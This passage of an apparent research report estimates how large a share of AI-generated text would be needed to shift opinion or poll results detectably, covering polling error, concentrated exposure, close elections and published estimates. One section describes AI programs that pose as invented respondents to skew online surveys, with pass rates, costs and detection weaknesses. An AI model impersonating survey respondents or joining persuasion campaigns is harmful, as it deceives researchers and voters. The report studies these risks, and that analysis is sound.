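The original curve and the straight line nearly agree for small shifts, because the curve has hardly begun to flatten there. They differ most for two polls of 1,000 people, which could not reliably detect the effect at any share if the original curve is right. The logarithmic curve flattens much sooner, which raises the share needed for a 1-point shift from 12% to 68%.

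If opinion has a tipping point, the size of the polls doesn't matter, because the shift beyond that point is 4 points, which is large enough for any of the polls considered here to detect. The 25% threshold comes from the naming experiment, and other assumptions put it anywhere from 11% to 43%. Nobody has shown that opinion on a political issue has a tipping point.

### Text that reaches people who already agree

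The example spreads the AI posts evenly, with 6 for each person. Suppose instead that a tenth of the population sees all of them, at 60 posts each. Those readers would move by 9.5 points at first and 3.8 points after the effect fades. Averaged over everyone, the shift would be 0.38 points, compared with just over 1 point with an even spread. The average is lower only because the curve flattens, so each additional post moves a reader less.

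The shift will be smaller still if most of those readers are already convinced, because someone who rates a policy at 100 out of 100 cannot move any higher. If three quarters of the exposed group were in that position, the average shift would be less than 0.1 points, and detecting it would take two polls of about 1.6 million people each. Exposure to the Russian posts of 2016 was even more concentrated than this, mostly among strong Republicans.

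### Polling errors and outside events

Larger polls reduce only random error. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues) compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 American state-level elections with the actual results. The typical error was about 3.5 percentage points, twice what the usual margins of error imply. The published 95% intervals contained the result for only 73% of polls in Senate races and 88% in presidential ones.

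All polls of the same election shared part of this error. This shared bias averaged 2.1 points in Senate races, 2.3 in governor's races and 1.2 in presidential races. It arises partly because pollsters have trouble reaching the same kinds of people and make similar guesses about who will vote.

A constant bias would not affect this estimate of change. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues note that if every poll understates support for a policy by 2 points, the error cancels when one poll is subtracted from another. But the bias can change between polls. For example, supporters of a trailing candidate are less likely to answer surveys, so bad news can lower a candidate's measured support without changing anyone's vote. A wave of hostile AI-generated posts could do the same.

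Even a modest change in bias between two polls would make a shift in opinion harder to detect. Suppose that change has a standard deviation of 1 scale point. Multiplying by 2.8, as before, puts the smallest detectable shift at 2.8 points or more, however many people the pollsters interview. In the worked example, the AI share would then have to reach about 48%.

Real events can also move opinion between two polls. National events affect every region, so comparing regions would help separate their effect from that of AI text. Suppose AI text favoring one side rose from nothing to 30% of what people read in some regions and to 10% in others. The example's assumptions imply shifts of 2.1 and 0.9 points. Detecting that 1.2-point difference would take four polls of about 19,000 people each, one before and one after in each group of regions. Even then, opinion in the regions with more AI text might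 have been changing for other reasons.

### AI programs that answer surveys

AI could also change poll results without changing anyone's opinion. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that takes online surveys as an invented person. It kept track of its earlier answers, made typing mistakes to suit the person's education, and passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. When instructed to favour Republicans, it chose the Republican presidential candidate 97% of the time, up from 38%, but its stated party membership hardly changed.

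Westwood then analyzed seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents each. Adding 10 to 52 fake answers to each poll would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead.

The same arithmetic applies to a scale from 0 to 100. If average opinion is 50, replacing 20 of 1,000 respondents with programs that always answer 100 raises the average by 1 point. In the worked example, AI would have to write 12% of what everyone reads about the issue to shift real people's average opinion that much. If the share of fake respondents and their answers stayed constant, the bias would cancel out when comparing polls, as other constant biases do, but a rise in their share would look like a change in opinion.

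Researchers disagree about how often AI programs answer online surveys. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, chose five tests that AI programs often failed and people rarely did. Only 2.4% of people who took the survey in person failed at least one. Across seven online platforms, that share ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Prolific's rate was not significantly higher than the in-person rate. Some of the online failures may have come from people who looked up or pasted answers.

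Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Those who failed the tests thought it much more acceptable, and removing them lowered the average rating among MTurk respondents from 2.33 to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person group's average.

Another study found far fewer AI respondents. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, it flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. Prolific paid for the study and built the detector, and Westwood objected that outsiders could not check it. The study also used participants with good records, which may partly explain why it found fewer AI respondents. Both studies found that MTurk was much worse than the other platforms.

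Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that passing one survey is much easier than operating inside a survey panel, where a program would also need an account with a believable history and would have to avoid checks on devices and behaviour. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the argument is sound. Westwood also acknowledges that fake respondents would need an invitation from the panel, and that polls which draw their samples from lists of addresses are probably immune. *Public opinion trends in American society* similarly notes that the problem almost disappears in face-to-face interviews.

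The low rates on good platforms may not last. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) reports that researchers have attributed them to surveys paying too little to cover the cost and risk of running a program. The one program that passed all of Zhang and colleagues' tests was designed with full knowledge of those tests, and it cost $6.23 per survey to earn $1. That loss would deter someone taking surveys for money, but it would do little to deter someone trying to change a poll. At that price, 52 fake answers would cost about $320, plus the cost of getting the accounts into the panel.

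Detection also depends on what pollsters record. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that existing methods were little better than chance at identifying surveys completed entirely by an AI program. Zhang and colleagues' most effective test used typing speed and pasting, which a spreadsheet of finished answers does not include. Researchers who want to measure a 1-point shift in opinion would be safer with address-based samples or in-person interviews, but these are expensive, so the samples are usually smaller.

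### Small shifts in close votes

A shift far too small for a poll to detect can change the winner of an election, because an election counts every ballot and so has no sampling error. Suppose a candidate would lose 49.8% to 50.2%. If just over 0.2% of voters switch to that candidate, the candidate wins. Two polls would need almost a million people each to detect that change reliably.

The formula gives a rough estimate of the AI share needed to change the votes of 0.2% of people. If opinions follow a bell curve centered on the midpoint, with a standard deviation of 30 scale points, shifting everyone by 1 point moves about 1.3% of people across the midpoint. Changing 0.2% of votes would then require a shift of about 0.15 points, which the worked example reaches at an AI share of about 1.5%.

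That figure might be reasonable for a ballot measure on an unfamiliar policy. For a presidential race it is probably much too low, because campaign messages have little effect on voters who know the candidates and parties. If AI posts were a tenth as persuasive in such a race, the share would have to be about 19%. It would have to be even larger if few people were undecided and near the midpoint.

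Very close votes are also uncommon. If the leads in competitive races were spread around zero with a standard deviation of 6 points, a switch by 0.2% of voters would change the winner in about 3% of them. A candidate's gaffe or rain on election day could also have changed the winner in those races.

The American election of 2016 shows that a small difference can change the result when it affects many places at once. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues note that Donald Trump beat forecasts by about 2 points and won nearly all the key swing states, although The New York Times had given Hillary Clinton an 85% chance of winning the day before. This was a polling error rather than a measured effect of persuasion, but a similar shift in votes would have had the same consequences. Velez and colleagues warn that an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election.

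### How other estimates compare

The closest published calculation is by Chen and colleagues, who also multiplied exposure by effect. They used the response to their Meta advertisement for a chatbot to estimate that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. Those votes equal 0.04% of the people shown the advertisement, far below what any poll could detect.

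In the formula, R was about 0.009, and a lasting effect of 5 percentage points replaced E(k) × P. Chen and colleagues did not adjust for opposing messages or for chatbots being less persuasive outside a survey, so their estimate is low only because so few people started a conversation. AI-generated posts in a news feed would reach many more people but probably have a smaller effect on each.

Chen and colleagues estimated that a month of YouTube advertising would yield 21,000 votes, assuming 42 million viewers and only 1% of the survey effect. With the experts' median of 14%, the same calculation gives 294,000 votes, or 0.7% of viewers.

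The vaccine study that CIDRAP describes reached a much larger figure, although it concerned Facebook links in general rather than AI-generated text. Jennifer Allen and other researchers measured the effects of 130 headlines in surveys, predicted the effects of 13,206 links and weighted them by each link's views. They estimated that misleading stories that fact-checkers had not flagged lowered users' intention to get vaccinated by 2.28 percentage points on average. Flagged falsehoods were more harmful per view, but they lowered it by only 0.05 points because they received just 0.3% of the views.

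If the experts' median discount and a persistence of 40% also applied to those headlines, the 2.28 points would shrink to about 0.13. Such a campaign could therefore look powerful or negligible, depending largely on how much of a survey effect carries over into everyday life, as in the worked example.

Simulations of whole societies produce larger shifts because everyone in them keeps taking part in the discussion. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) placed 80 AI agents among 200 simulated people, a share of 29%, and had the agents argue against the majority for 50 rounds. Where the majority view was weak, as on capitalism, many of the simulated people changed sides. On feminism, where it was strong, supporters mostly became neutral. This is consistent with the formula, in which settled opinions take more persuasion to change, but the size of the simulated shifts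 depends on how readily language models playing people change their minds.

Published forecasts are harder to compare because they rarely specify the size of the shift. The RAND Forecasting Initiative reported that its forecasters expected AI disinformation to change the flow of information more slowly than a group of invited experts did. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 15% chance that OpenAI would rate one of its models as a high persuasion risk by the end of 2025, but that rating concerns what a model can do rather than whom it reaches. The prediction market question *Will AI have a significant impact on a national (general) election* showed an 82% chance of such an impact in an OECD country before 2028. Any "noticeable change" in voters' behaviour or perceptions that could be attributed to AI would count, so a shift of 10 points or of a fraction of a point could qualify.
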